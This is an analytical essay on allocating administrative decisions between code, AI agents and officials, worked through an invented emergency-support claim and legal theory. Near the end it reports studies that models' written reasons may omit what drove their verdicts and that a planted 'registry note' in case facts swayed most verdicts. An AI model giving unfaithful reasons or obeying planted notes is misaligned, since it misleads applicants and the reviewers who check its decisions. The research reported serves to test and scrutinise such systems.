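# Dividing Administrative Decisions Between Fixed Rules, AI Agents and Human Officials

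## How an administrative decision divides into rules, judgment and discretion

Administrative law governs what public authorities may do, how they must do it, and how people can challenge the result. Much of it is applied in individual decisions, such as whether a family gets a housing benefit, how much tax a shopkeeper owes, or whether a student may stay in the country. Public authorities make millions of these decisions a year and have long used software for parts of the work. Because language models can read a file and reason about it, an authority can now divide a decision between fixed program code, an AI agent and a human official. Allocation means assigning a decision, or a single legal condition within it, to one of these three.

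An individual decision follows a fairly standard sequence. The authority first finds the facts. In Germany it must investigate them on its own initiative, according to *Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG)*, a summary of the German statute by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation. The authority then works out which legal provision applies and what its terms mean, and checks the facts against each of its conditions. Where the law allows more than one outcome, the authority chooses. It then gives reasons for its decision. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) finds that administrative law in most democracies requires this for consequential decisions. Finally, somebody else can review the result, often another official first and then a court. In practice the steps overlap, because an official who finds a term unclear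 will often go back for more facts.

### Fixed rules, standards, judgment and discretion

A legal provision usually combines several conditions, each of which is a predicate. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026), a paper on software that checks the actions of AI agents, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Comparing two timestamps shows whether the disclosure was on time, but not whether the conflict was "material".

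The three-day limit is a fixed rule because a set procedure can apply it to stated facts without interpretation, so the same input always gives the same result. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a design for running legal clauses by machine, uses this property to let anyone verify a recorded decision later by running the clause again on the same input. A program can work out what follows from a date once someone has entered it, but it cannot determine from the date alone whether the date is correct.

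"Material", "reasonable" and "good cause" are standards, which are norms whose content people work out only when they apply them. Legal theorists compare rules and standards by how much effort each takes to write and to apply, but the task a standard leaves to whoever applies it matters more directly for allocation. A judgment predicate is one that needs interpretation or weighing but is still meant to have a legally right answer.

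Rhodes points out that whether a question is settled by a fixed rule or by judgment does not depend on how difficult it is. Calculating a pension from forty years of contributions may take an official an afternoon, but every step follows a fixed rule. Deciding that a man in a coma had good cause to miss a deadline is a judgment, even though the answer is obvious to anyone who reads the file.

Discretion is a legal power to choose among several lawful outcomes. An authority has discretion, for example, if it may close a noisy bar, shorten its hours or merely warn the owner. Two careful officials who read the same file and reach opposite results may both have acted lawfully if the matter is one of discretion. If they were applying a judgment predicate, at least one of them has made a mistake, even if nobody can prove which. Judgment and discretion are easy to confuse because an official deciding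 a hard question can feel as free to choose as one exercising discretion.

A judge can normally replace an authority's answer on a judgment predicate with her own, but she has less power over a discretionary decision. Germany's Federal Fiscal Court explained this limit in *Erlass von Erbschaftsteuer aus sachlichen Billigkeitsgründen (Rechtslage vor dem 1.1.2009)* (2013), the case of an heir who wanted his inheritance tax reduced because he had inherited a worthless claim against an insolvent company. The court held that the tax office has discretion over whether to grant relief on grounds of fairness. A court that finds an error in such a decision can normally only annul it, and can order the relief itself only where the circumstances leave a single lawful outcome.

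Discretion still has legal limits. The authority must recognise that it has a choice and use that choice for the purpose of the statute. A discretionary decision is also unlawful if it rests on incorrect facts or ignores essential ones, as a Cologne court held in 1980 in a ruling summarised in University of Texas School of Law's *Administrative Law*.

German lawyers also recognise a category between judgment and discretion, the margin of judgment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). Courts normally review questions of judgment in full, but in a few fields they accept the authority's own assessment of an open legal term. Hwang (2016), in *Diskussionsbericht zum Vortrag von Matthias Jestaedt*, reports that German administrative law still largely distinguishes discretion from the margin of judgment, despite considerable criticism.

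### An emergency-support claim

An invented example shows how these categories apply to an ordinary case. A city pays emergency support to residents after a fire or flood damages their homes. Applicants must have lived in the city for six months before the emergency, have an income under €1,400 a month, and apply within 30 days unless they had good cause for being late. The city may waive repayment of an overpayment if recovering it would be unfair. A flood ruins Ana's flat on 10 April, and she applies on 28 May.

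| Condition | What Ana's file contains | First classification |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' residence | Entry in the population register on 1 October; seven weeks of the winter at her sick father's home in another city | Fixed rule |
| Income under €1,400 | €1,360 in wages, plus €90 from her employer for travel expenses | Fixed rule |
| Good cause for late filing | Application 18 days late; her father died on 2 May | Judgment predicate |
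| Waiver of repayment | The city paid €400 too much because it overlooked an insurance payment that she had reported | Judgment predicate ("unfair") joined to discretion ("may") |

Residence looks like the safest requirement to code if the statute refers to the population register. A program then subtracts one date from another, and Ana passes with nine days to spare. But if "lived" means actual presence, somebody has to decide whether seven weeks with a sick parent interrupt her residence, so the requirement contains a judgment predicate.

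Her income raises a similar but less visible problem. Counting her travel money moves her income from €40 below the limit to €50 above it. A statutory definition of income would settle whether the money counts. Without one, the programmer who decides which fields to add up is interpreting the law, probably without noticing. Similar problems have occurred at scale. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California, which typically failed because rules were coded wrongly or the software itself distorted policy.

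The dispute over good cause is instead about how much of a judgment drafters can turn into rules. A US Social Security regulation, eCFR's *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review*, lists four considerations, including whether the agency misled the claimant, and nine examples of circumstances where good cause "may exist". A death in the immediate family is one of the examples, but it does not guarantee acceptance, and the regulation expressly leaves the list open, so a claimant can also succeed for a reason that isn't on it. A programmer who coded the nine examples as rules and accepted Ana automatically would be treating a possible ground as a guaranteed one. Ana could have applied in the 22 days before her father died. One official might hold that against her and another might accept that she was nursing him, but only one of them would be right.

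How to classify the waiver condition is itself a legal dispute, and real courts have split over nearly the same words. German law on basic income support allows authorities to waive a claim if collecting it would be unfair (*unbillig*) in the individual case. LSG München's *Grundsicherung für Arbeitsuchende* (2024), a ruling of Bavaria's higher social court, concerned a woman who had failed to disclose a life-insurance policy worth about €14,500 in 2005. She owed €101,567.80, the whole of her benefits and insurance contributions over nine years. The court treated "unfair" and "may" as one inseparable discretionary decision. It therefore checked whether the authority had used its discretion, considered all the relevant circumstances and given considerations that supported its refusal to waive the debt, without deciding for itself whether recovery was unfair. It let the refusal stand. The judges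 acknowledged a contrary 2021 ruling from North Rhine-Westphalia, under which courts review the unfairness question in full.

Austria's Administrative Court reads almost identical wording in tax law as requiring two steps. Under VwGH (2013), the tax authority first establishes whether collecting the tax would be unfair. If it would not be, the authority has no discretion and must refuse relief. If it would be, the authority has discretion to decide whether to grant relief, based on fairness and expediency.

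American social security law requires officials to waive recovery of an overpayment once the conditions for a waiver are met. SSA's *Waiver Basics* (2026), part of the Social Security Administration's staff manual, commits the agency to waiving recovery when the person was not at fault and one of several further conditions holds, such as that recovery would be "against equity and good conscience". The federal appeals court in *Bracher v. Director Office of Workers' Compensation Programs*, a dispute over coal miners' benefits under the same provision, likewise described the waiver as required by law.

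The Bavarian judges argued that if unfairness were a separate question, the authority would have nothing left to choose, because it would have to waive recovery whenever recovery was unfair and refuse whenever it was not. This argument seems inconclusive. The same premise equally supports the American solution, which treats the whole decision as judgment, and the Austrian court evidently thinks that expediency still leaves something to weigh at the second step. Legislatures and courts decide which class the condition belongs to, because the words "may" and "unfair" do not settle it by themselves.

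The label affects what Ana can obtain in court. If the city refuses to waive the €400, a court that follows LSG München can normally only send the case back, while under an American-style rule she has a right to the waiver once she proves her case. The label can also determine whether a machine may make the decision. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automatic decision only where legislation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment.

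Regulators can also turn parts of a judgment into fixed rules. Under the SSA manual, overpayments too small to be worth pursuing have a separate waiver, and people who owe $2,000 or less don't have to complete the full application form. A regulation in FindLaw's *Against equity and good conscience; defined* gives the example of a man whose relative on the same earnings record was overpaid. He was without fault, lived in a different household and received none of the money, so recovery from him would be inequitable. A clerk could check the household and the payments against records, but deciding fault still takes judgment. Financial hardship is harder to reduce to rules. In SSA's *SSR 83-3a*, a woman was without fault for an overpayment of $4,829.70 but had $12,000 of equity in real property besides her own home, and someone had to decide that this was enough to rule out hardship.

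### Code, agents and officials

Fixed code carries out instructions that people wrote in advance. Rystrøm and colleagues call such programs hand-coded systems, to distinguish them from systems that derive their decision rules from data. On Ana's file, code can subtract the dates and compare the sums. It may also help at an earlier step, finding the norm that applies. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search, recommends deterministic methods for that step but warns against extending them to reconstructing facts, evaluative judgment or discretion. According to the paper, such a system should report when a query lies outside its coverage, whereas a statistical system would be more likely to return an answer.

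An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that gathers material, reasons over several steps and takes or proposes an action. It could request the father's death certificate, read Ana's letter, look up how the city treated earlier bereavements and draft a finding on good cause. In checked reasoning, a separate procedure tests the agent's work before the result takes effect. This may be a second reviewer or a logic solver, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from stated premises. A solver could catch an agent that skipped the income condition or treated an application 18 days late as on time. It could not establish that a death eight days before the deadline is good cause, because that is one of the premises it is given.

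A human official can do what the agent does, though usually more slowly, and can also question Ana in person. The official also holds an office with legal powers and duties, which matters most where the law grants a choice.

An authority can divide a single condition between more than one applier. *Law at the Speed of AI* assigns clauses that need interpretation to an evaluator named in advance, which can be a human reviewer, a specified model or a combination. By default, the evaluator's finding informs the decision but does not settle it. A city could likewise have an agent assess good cause and an official decide. Only observing officials at work can show whether they would really decide or just sign off on the agent's assessment.

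### Four tests for an allocation

Any allocation can be judged by its effects on consistency, individual rights, the quality of oversight and constitutional legitimacy.

Consistency means that like cases have like outcomes. Code is consistent in the simplest sense, because the same file gives the same result on every run, while two officials may well differ over Ana's lateness. But treating identical inputs identically is not quite the same as treating like cases alike. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months. Even when applied the same way every time, this rule may discriminate against women who took maternity leave.

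That is already a matter of individual rights, which include equal treatment, a fair hearing, understandable reasons and a real chance to contest the outcome. Even a correct refusal can violate these rights if Ana never learns which sum put her over the limit.

The quality of oversight depends on whether reviewers find wrong decisions and can correct them. Requiring a second signature on every file does little if the signatory never opens the files. Rystrøm and colleagues expect agents to make oversight harder because an agent's work is a continuing process with no single moment of decision, so supervisors have to watch and intervene while it runs.

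Constitutional legitimacy concerns the right to decide. It requires that the law authorises this kind of applier to make this kind of decision, that discretion stays with the office to which the legislature gave it, and that a responsible person answers for the outcome.

The four tests overlap with the five concerns about AI that Rystrøm and colleagues draw from research on public administration. Explainability and non-discrimination fall under individual rights, while transparency and accountability relate to both oversight and constitutional legitimacy. The fifth concern, whether the state has the skill to run such systems, affects every test. Rystrøm and colleagues do not list consistency separately, but it needs its own test because it is code's main advantage over officials.

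Legitimacy has two senses, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other. Normative legitimacy, which lawyers and philosophers debate, is whether an authority has the right to decide as it does, judged by legal and political principles. It includes constitutional legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy, which researchers measure with surveys and experiments, is whether the people affected accept the decision and the decision-maker as rightful. Ana may be entirely content if an agent that no statute authorises approves her claim within a minute. But if a patient official with full legal authority refuses it for good reasons, she may never accept that he had the right to do so.

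## Arguments from legal theory about which norms suit a machine

Every legislature chooses how much of a norm to specify in advance and how much to leave to whoever applies it. Legal theorists have debated this choice for decades, mostly with judges and police officers in mind. They usually assume that a norm is either a rule that anyone can apply mechanically or a standard that needs a person to apply it. AI agents don't fit this division, because they are machines that can read a letter and write reasons. Some of the older arguments therefore apply to them better than others.

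### The cost of writing a norm and of applying it

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while adjudicators decide what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to create, because somebody has to research the possible circumstances and write provisions for them. Standards usually take more work to use. An official has to work out what "good cause" means for each late applicant, and applicants have to guess what the official will conclude or pay a lawyer to do so. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out what it requires with little effort or expense.

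The number of cases therefore matters a great deal. A city that expects a dozen late claims wastes money if it writes rules for every contingency, but a national agency that decides a million of them without such rules pays for much the same reasoning each time.

An invented example adds an AI agent to the comparison between rules and standards. A detailed rule on late filing costs €1,000,000 to research, draft and code, plus €10 per case. A bare standard costs €100,000 to write, plus €200 of an official's time per case. An agent applying that standard costs €300,000 to set up, because the authority also has to write guidance and test the system, plus €20 per case.

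| Invented figures | Rule in code | Standard, officials | Standard, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and setting up | €1,000,000 | €100,000 | €300,000 |
| Applying, per case | €10 | €200 | €20 |
| Errors, averaged over all cases | €40 | €30 | €20 |
| 100,000 cases, ignoring errors | €2.0 million | €20.1 million | €2.3 million |
| 100,000 cases, including errors | €6.0 million | €23.1 million | €4.3 million |

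If we ignore errors at first, handling *n* cases costs 1,000,000 + 10*n* with the rule, 300,000 + 20*n* with the agent and 100,000 + 200*n* with officials. The rule is cheaper than officials above about 4,737 cases (900,000 / 190). The agent is cheaper than officials above about 1,111 cases (200,000 / 180), and the rule is cheaper than the agent above 70,000 cases (700,000 / 10). An office with 20,000 late claims a year should therefore have coded a rule when officials were the only alternative. With an agent available, it should keep the standard and have the agent apply it, assuming that it recovers the set-up cost within one year.

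Wrong decisions also have costs, such as an appeal or a month without money for a family entitled to it. Suppose these costs average €40 per case under the rule, €30 with officials and €20 with the agent. The full cost per case is then €50 under the rule, €230 with officials and €40 with the agent. The rule now has both a higher setup cost and a higher cost per case than the agent, so the agent is cheaper at every volume. The agent also becomes cheaper than the officials slightly earlier, at about 1,053 cases.

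This result depends heavily on the estimate that the agent's errors cost €20 per case. At €35, the rule is again the better choice above 140,000 cases. An average of €20 could mean that one decision in a hundred is wrong at a cost of €2,000, or one in ten at €200, and only tests of real models can establish whether either is realistic. The average also doesn't show how errors cluster. Officials' mistakes tend to scatter, while a coding mistake hits every applicant in the same position, and an agent may have a blind spot that affects thousands of similar files. Finally, the authority pays the officials' salaries but the applicant bears much of the cost of a wrong refusal, so an authority that looks only at its own budget will leave out much of the cost of errors.

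### Rules that run out and rules that misfire

H. L. A. Hart gave the classic explanation of why even carefully drafted rules leave gaps. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a motor car, but the meaning of "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart called this feature of language open texture. Drafters cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they missed. An official who meets such a case has to choose, and Hart thought this choice resembles making law.

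With fixed code, open texture mostly causes problems when facts enter the program. According to *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026), tax software succeeds because its inputs are mostly numbers, its reasoning is mostly arithmetic, and the facts are already digital. Illegal outcomes mostly arise when people manipulate how real events are sorted into accounting categories. Ana's travel money was a problem of this kind.

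An agent has an advantage here because it may notice that a case is odd. It could flag the seven weeks at her father's home, which a program that reads only the register date would miss. But if Hart is right, an agent that then decides what "lived" means in a case the legislature never considered is making a small piece of law, just as an official would.

Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), examined a different fault. Even a perfectly clear rule can give the wrong result for its own purpose, because it generalises and so covers some cases it shouldn't and misses others it should cover. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell 2021) gives the example of a 1960 Federal Aviation Administration rule that barred airline pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. The rule grounded many pilots whose risk was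 far lower than that of younger colleagues who kept flying.

Schauer argues that an official who sets a rule aside whenever it fails its purpose is applying the purpose directly, not following the rule. An agency that wants predictable decisions, or wants to keep certain questions away from front-line officials, must therefore accept that its rules will sometimes fail their purpose. Large agencies often accept this knowingly. Bell describes, for example, how the US Social Security Administration uses a grid to assess whether enough jobs exist for a disabled claimant. The grid gives a yes or no for each combination of age, education and physical capacity.

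Part of the misfit comes from the rule's simplicity, however, which Kaplow insists is separate from the choice between rules and standards. A rule that combined age with several measures of health would still be a rule, but it would ground fewer healthy pilots. Bell expects that there would be fewer wrong decisions if machine learning allowed rules to take virtually innumerable factors into account. In the invented figures, the rule's €40 error cost would fall. Its drafting cost would probably rise, and ordinary people would find it harder to know how the rule applied to them. Bell also doubts that American courts would accept a regulation based on a correlation nobody can explain, even if it predicts well.

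### Different meanings of discretion

Ronald Dworkin disagreed with Hart about what happens when no rule settles a case, and his argument helps to distinguish the tasks that an authority might give an agent. "The Model of Rules" (1967) describes a sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has only weak discretion, since he must use judgment but can get the answer wrong. Dworkin also calls discretion weak when an official has the last word, so that even a wrong answer stands. If the lieutenant instead tells the sergeant to pick any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion, because his orders do not determine whom he should choose. Dworkin argued that judges in hard cases lack strong discretion, because legal principles still bind them when the rules do not settle the case.

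"Good cause" resembles the order to take the most experienced men. The German margin of judgment is close to having the last word, and a clause under which an authority "may" waive a debt resembles the order to pick any five. The distinction affects how evaluators can test an agent. On Dworkin's view, they can compare its findings on good cause with a right answer, even if lawyers disagree about what that answer is. Strong discretion, as in the waiver clause, has no right answer to compare against. If an agent matched past officials on every waiver, that would show that it could imitate them, but not that it chose well.

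Kenneth Culp Davis was more interested in controlling discretion than in classifying it. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969) he said that an officer has discretion whenever the effective limits on his power leave him a choice, a much wider definition than Dworkin's strong sense of discretion. Davis accepted that government needs discretion but thought it had far more than it needed. He wanted agencies to narrow discretion with rules and to structure what remained by publishing their policies, findings, reasons and precedents, so that one case would guide the next. He also wanted a second officer or a court to check how officers used their discretion.

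Davis's programme suits machines better than a straight choice between code and officials does. An agent could retrieve every earlier bereavement case, show how the city decided each one, and warn an official who is about to depart from them. It could also follow published guidance itself. The programme is weakest on reasons, because Davis wanted officials to disclose why they had decided as they did, and an agent can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with what produced its answer. A reviewer can usefully check whether the explanation supports the result, but that check does not show how the agent reached it.

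### Automating rules and leaving standards to people

The best-known proposal in this literature is to automate decisions governed by rules and leave those governed by standards to people. Citron, in *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 article on American benefits and enforcement systems, derived it from the way software works. A program fixes the outcome for a given set of facts in advance, so an agency that automates a policy has chosen to govern by rules. She thought this a good choice where consistency matters more than flexibility, or where officials' prejudices pose a greater risk than automation bias, the tendency of people to follow machine output even when other evidence contradicts it.

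In her view, agencies should not automate a policy that lets people plead circumstances the software cannot anticipate. She names two signs of such a policy in a legal text: the word "may", and an indeterminate term that makes the decision-maker weigh conflicting norms. By this test, officials would decide both whether Ana had good cause and whether to waive her €400 debt.

Citron anticipated the objection that her rule merely replaces programmers' distortions with officials' prejudices. Her answer, which follows Davis fairly closely, is that software can list the factors officials should consider and require them to enter their reasons and the weight they gave each factor. Citron also feared that cost would determine how decisions were divided before anyone had debated the question. She reports an account from Massachusetts in which information technology specialists dissuaded officials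 from benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* argues that most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code will fail because programmers seek to eliminate the ambiguity and flexibility that legal language depends on.

AI agents undermine the technical half of this case. A language model can read about a father's death in a letter, compare it with the examples in a regulation and draft a finding, even if nobody anticipated the death or rewrote the standard as code. Citron was describing the software of 2008 when she wrote that policies requiring discretion "cannot be automated". Anyone who makes that claim now has to mean that authorities *should not* automate such policies, and needs different reasons.

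In *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) call for more human control in complex decisions where the file is large and partly unstructured, past data do not cover the relevant facts, it is unclear which law applies, and competing rights must be balanced. Most of these conditions describe weaknesses of systems that learn from historical data. Their example is a public body that abandoned an AI tool for housing benefit because the legislation changed too often for the tool to estimate income in advance. An agent that can read the amended statute has a better chance of handling such changes, though it may still misread the statute. But the objection to a machine balancing competing rights was never only that it would fail to produce an answer.

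Citron's two signs therefore no longer lead to the same conclusion. The case for having an official interpret an indeterminate term now depends on factors such as error rates, the quality of the reasons, and whether the applicant can speak to someone. The case for having an official exercise a power conferred by "may" depends on whom the legislature trusted with the choice, so a more capable model does not weaken it. Agents also lack the strict consistency of code, which was part of automation's appeal to Citron. An agent may reach different findings for two widows with the same story because one writes better letters.

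Cost could also push lawmakers towards standards, the reverse of Citron's fear that cheap code would push agencies towards crude rules. In the invented figures, an agent makes the standard €700,000 cheaper to set up than the rule, which gives a hurried legislature a reason to write "good cause" without defining it. Somebody still has to decide what the words mean, and it may well be whoever writes the agent's instructions. This seems at least as serious as the original worry. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later article by Citron and Ryan Calo, argues that agencies which automate give up the expertise that justifies their authority, and that they should adopt only tools that strengthen that justification.

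### Instructions computed for each case

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect technology to make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would enact a goal, and a predictive system would turn it into micro-directives, which are specific instructions for each person and situation. A driver's dashboard would show the speed limit for that road in the current weather, instead of a fixed limit of 55 miles per hour or an order to drive reasonably. Ana would have received a message with a new filing date after her father's death. In Kaplow's terms, the law would get its content before people act, as with a rule, but no one would have to draft for every contingency.

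Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* makes the more modest prediction that growing computing power should favour standards. The main drawback of standards is that people cannot tell how an adjudicator will apply them, and better legal search and prediction reduce that uncertainty. This prediction is nearly the opposite of what Citron feared, and AI agents make it more plausible than it was in 2008. Before filing, a claimant could ask the city's agent how it would treat her lateness, though the answer would be much more useful if the city were bound by it.

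One problem for Casey and Niblett's stronger claim is that somebody must first specify the law's purpose. They themselves point out that an algorithm designed only to minimise accidents would set the speed limit at zero, so somebody has to decide how many accidents to accept in exchange for faster journeys. Bello y Villarino (2023), in *A Tale of Two Automated States*, similarly argues that using AI to design policy requires authorities to decide explicitly on objectives, boundary conditions and preferences. Legislators often avoid such decisions. A majority may agree on the words "good cause" while some members want to spare the bereaved and others mainly want to punish carelessness.

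Casey and Niblett also suggest avoiding this problem by having the system predict what past adjudicators would have decided. This reduces the influence of unusual judges, but it preserves any bias that most judges shared, and the law stops developing if no new human decisions follow. A language model does not need numerical weights because it accepts a purpose in ordinary words, but it must then strike the balance itself, by a method nobody has written down. The distinction between deciding in advance and deciding in the individual case still applies, but who makes the decision and how easily others can see it both change.

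### Where the discretion goes

Public administration scholars noticed the shift well before language models. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, studied large executive agencies in which front-line officials, or street-level bureaucrats, once had ample discretion over individual clients. Computers first confined these officials to filling in forms on a screen, then replaced them entirely in some fields. Discretion moved to the system analysts and software designers who decide what the program counts. If a designer wrongly treats travel money as income, the error harms everyone with a travel allowance, rather than just one official's clients.

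Their Dutch examples, student grants and traffic fines, were routine decisions made in very large numbers, so they are weak evidence about norms like good cause. Bell nevertheless expects something similar from machine learning. If an agency makes an algorithm's results binding, it needs fewer front-line officials but depends on data specialists, whom non-expert leaders may find even harder to manage. If the results are only advisory, the agency has to decide when staff may override them, and letting them do so freely brings back the inconsistency the algorithm was meant to remove.

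The designers' choices do not automatically become law. Bell explains the American position with a hypothetical rule that petrol stations deceive customers if they fail to post octane ratings. If the Federal Trade Commission adopts this as a binding regulation, it need only prove that the ratings were missing, but if it issues the rule as guidance, it must still prove deception in each case. By the same logic, a programmer who turns "good cause" into a 14-day grace period after a death has written guidance at best, and an applicant who files on day 15 can still argue from the statute.

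She can at least find the 14 days in the code. With an agent, the discretion is divided among more people. City staff write the guidance, a company trains the model, and a manager sets the threshold for referring a file to an official. They may well never have considered how to treat a death eight days before a deadline, and the model's answer may become the city's practice anyway. Davis's remedy of publishing guidance and precedents would at least show that somebody has to settle the point, though whether any of these parties is entitled to do so is a question of legitimacy.

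Young, Bullock and Lecy, in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (2019), offer managers a way to decide how far to rely on AI. They use "artificial discretion" for cases where AI performs tasks that require nontrivial decisions, a much looser notion than a legal power to choose. They compare it with human discretion according to how specific the task is and how complex the environment is. Checking Ana's entry in the population register is a specific task in a simple environment. Judging good cause is a far less specific task. Tracing an organised fraud across several landlords and bank accounts would also involve a complex environment. They find that AI can increase scale, lower cost and improve quality at the task level, but they have serious concerns about equity, manageability and political feasibility.

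The framework can accommodate AI agents, which widen the range of unspecific tasks that a machine can attempt. It has more trouble with legal powers. Any manager would consider the waiver of Ana's €400 an easy case, since the mistake was the city's, but the word "may" still gives the choice to the city. Specificity and complexity help predict how well a machine will do a task, but they don't determine whether the law allows an authority to delegate it to a machine.

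## Arguments about what makes an automated public decision legitimate

An authority may have no right to use a machine even if it judges good cause better than the authority's officials do. Arguments about that right mostly concern four criteria: whether the power to decide was lawfully delegated, whether there are reasons a court can review, whether the individual is considered, and whether an identifiable person answers for the result. Code, AI agents and officials each do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

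### Lawful delegation

American administrative law has long dealt with agencies that know more than their overseers. Congress gives an agency power because the agency has expertise that Congress lacks, but the agency may then pursue its own aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that people who hand decisions to advanced AI face a similar problem, and draws five lessons from administrative law.

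The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and the major questions doctrine requires Congress to be explicit about matters of great significance. Caputo suggests limiting delegations to AI in the same way and reserving some decisions for people. In "hard look" review, judges who cannot assess an agency's science still check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, so procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. Notice and comment, in which agencies publish draft rules and respond to objections, supports a duty to let affected people take part. Caputo also draws two more general lessons, that the law can balance an agent's competence against the risk that it pursues the wrong aims, and that relying on someone else's expertise is not always a mistake.

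Caputo calls this analysis preliminary, and his examples come from the governance of AI itself, such as setting the thresholds at which a company must evaluate the risks of its models. Under his analysis, an AI agent could probably assess good cause in Ana's claim, because a regulation that lists considerations and examples gives more guidance than many statutes give an agency. But the nondelegation doctrine concerns what power a legislature may give to an agency, and does not settle whether the agency may pass that power on.

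An official gets the power to decide through a legal appointment. Code that only computes what the statute has fixed does not need that power. An AI agent that decides whether a death eight days before the deadline excuses Ana for missing it is exercising that power, so the city needs either a legal basis for giving it to the agent or an official who considers the agent's advice and makes the actual decision.

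### Reasons and the rule against adding them later

Suppose the city refuses Ana's claim as late, and its lawyer realises during her appeal that the court will probably accept her bereavement as an excuse. He would now prefer to argue that her travel money put her over the income limit, but American law does not let him. Brandes (2026) explains in *Record Sufficiency* that courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones. The Supreme Court has justified this rule as promoting accountability and sparing litigants from having to respond to changing reasons. European Union law also requires institutions to state their reasoning clearly, and it treats a missing statement as a defect even if the decision was right.

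Code can satisfy this rule easily, because the condition that an applicant failed is also what produced the refusal. It can also list every failed condition. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) finds that the explanations language models write for denied requests can be faithful to the rules and still give the applicant no way forward. If Ana's letter mentions only her lateness, she may win on that point and still be refused because of her income. A notice should therefore state every ground that would be enough by itself to support the refusal.

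AI agents raise a harder problem, because even the reasons they write at the time of a decision may have had little influence on it. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews evidence that a model's reasoning text can omit factors that affected its answer, and that models trained to write irrelevant reasoning can still answer correctly.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether seven open-weight models changed their verdicts on legal questions when the legal authority changed. They kept the facts of each case fixed and changed the authority in the question, for instance from the right to private life to the ban on torture. When told to name the governing authority, the models named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed in only 30% to 76.7% of the human rights and US Supreme Court cases.

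An unchanged verdict is not always a fault, because the same treatment of a prisoner may violate both rights or neither. In a set of contract questions where the correct answer did differ, the verdict should always have changed, but it did so in only 50% to 66.7% of cases. Five of the models were also given case facts containing a fake "registry note" that dictated a verdict. They gave that verdict in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, although it differed from their original answer in only 18.5% to 41.4%.

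Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a test that more closely resembles a refused application. Small open models chose among several candidates and named a fact as missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi then added such a fact and asked again. With three models, the added fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did, but this result did not recur with three other models. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing, an error that an official could catch by reading the file.

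Both studies used models far weaker than those an authority could buy in late 2026, and Sadhu and colleagues had about thirty cases per comparison. The studies are therefore better evidence that fluent reasons need testing than evidence of how often a current agent's reasons would fail.

The reasons people give can also fail to reflect how they decided. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes writing a plausible rationale from explaining a decision, and cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. *Judge AI* (2026) compares GPT's rationales with those from an earlier experiment on 31 judges. Three judges reached decisions that did not match their reasoning. Sympathy for a party had influenced the judges, but their rationales did not mention it.

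The rule against after-the-fact reasons therefore fixes the grounds an authority must defend, but it has never guaranteed that those grounds are what led the decision-maker to the decision. On this understanding, text written by a model can count as the reasons for a decision if it exists before the decision takes effect, if someone with the power to decide adopts it, and if the authority must rely on it to defend the decision in court. Text that a model writes to justify a result already reached by other means should not count.

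This answer is acceptable only if the authority also tests whether the agent's stated reasons affect its decisions. Otherwise the agent may accept one bereaved applicant and refuse the next while citing the same guidance to both. The authority can change a stated ground in a set of test files and see whether the decision changes accordingly. It can also have the agent record a finding on each condition and let code compute the outcome from those findings, although what led the agent to each finding would remain uncertain.

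### What the record of a decision must hold

Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if someone who sees only the record and the material it cites can explain the result, see its limits, derive it again (or see why they can't) and challenge it. The record must also be true. Brandes derives ten questions from these requirements. The paper's examples concern objects, such as an image released for a campaign, but most of the questions also apply to Ana's late filing.

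| Matter | Invented entry for Ana |
|---|---|
| Question decided | Did she have good cause for applying 18 days late? |
| Why the answer was open | Her father died on 2 May, but she could have applied in the 22 days before |
| Evidence | Her letter, the death certificate and the date of application |
| Rule applied | The good-cause clause and the city's bereavement guidance, third version |
| Who decided | A named official, on an agent's draft |
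| Limits | Settles lateness only, not income or residence |
| What the result depends on | The certificate is genuine |
| Can someone derive it again? | Only in part, because it rests on judgment |
| How to challenge it | Written objection within one month |

Software can check whether such a record is complete but not whether it is true. Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records and put one defect in each copy. A standard format check rejected every copy that lacked a required field and none of the others. It also accepted a record whose fields for the claim, rule, limits and route of challenge were all empty. Brandes's additional checks catch more defects, but a false record can pass all of them.

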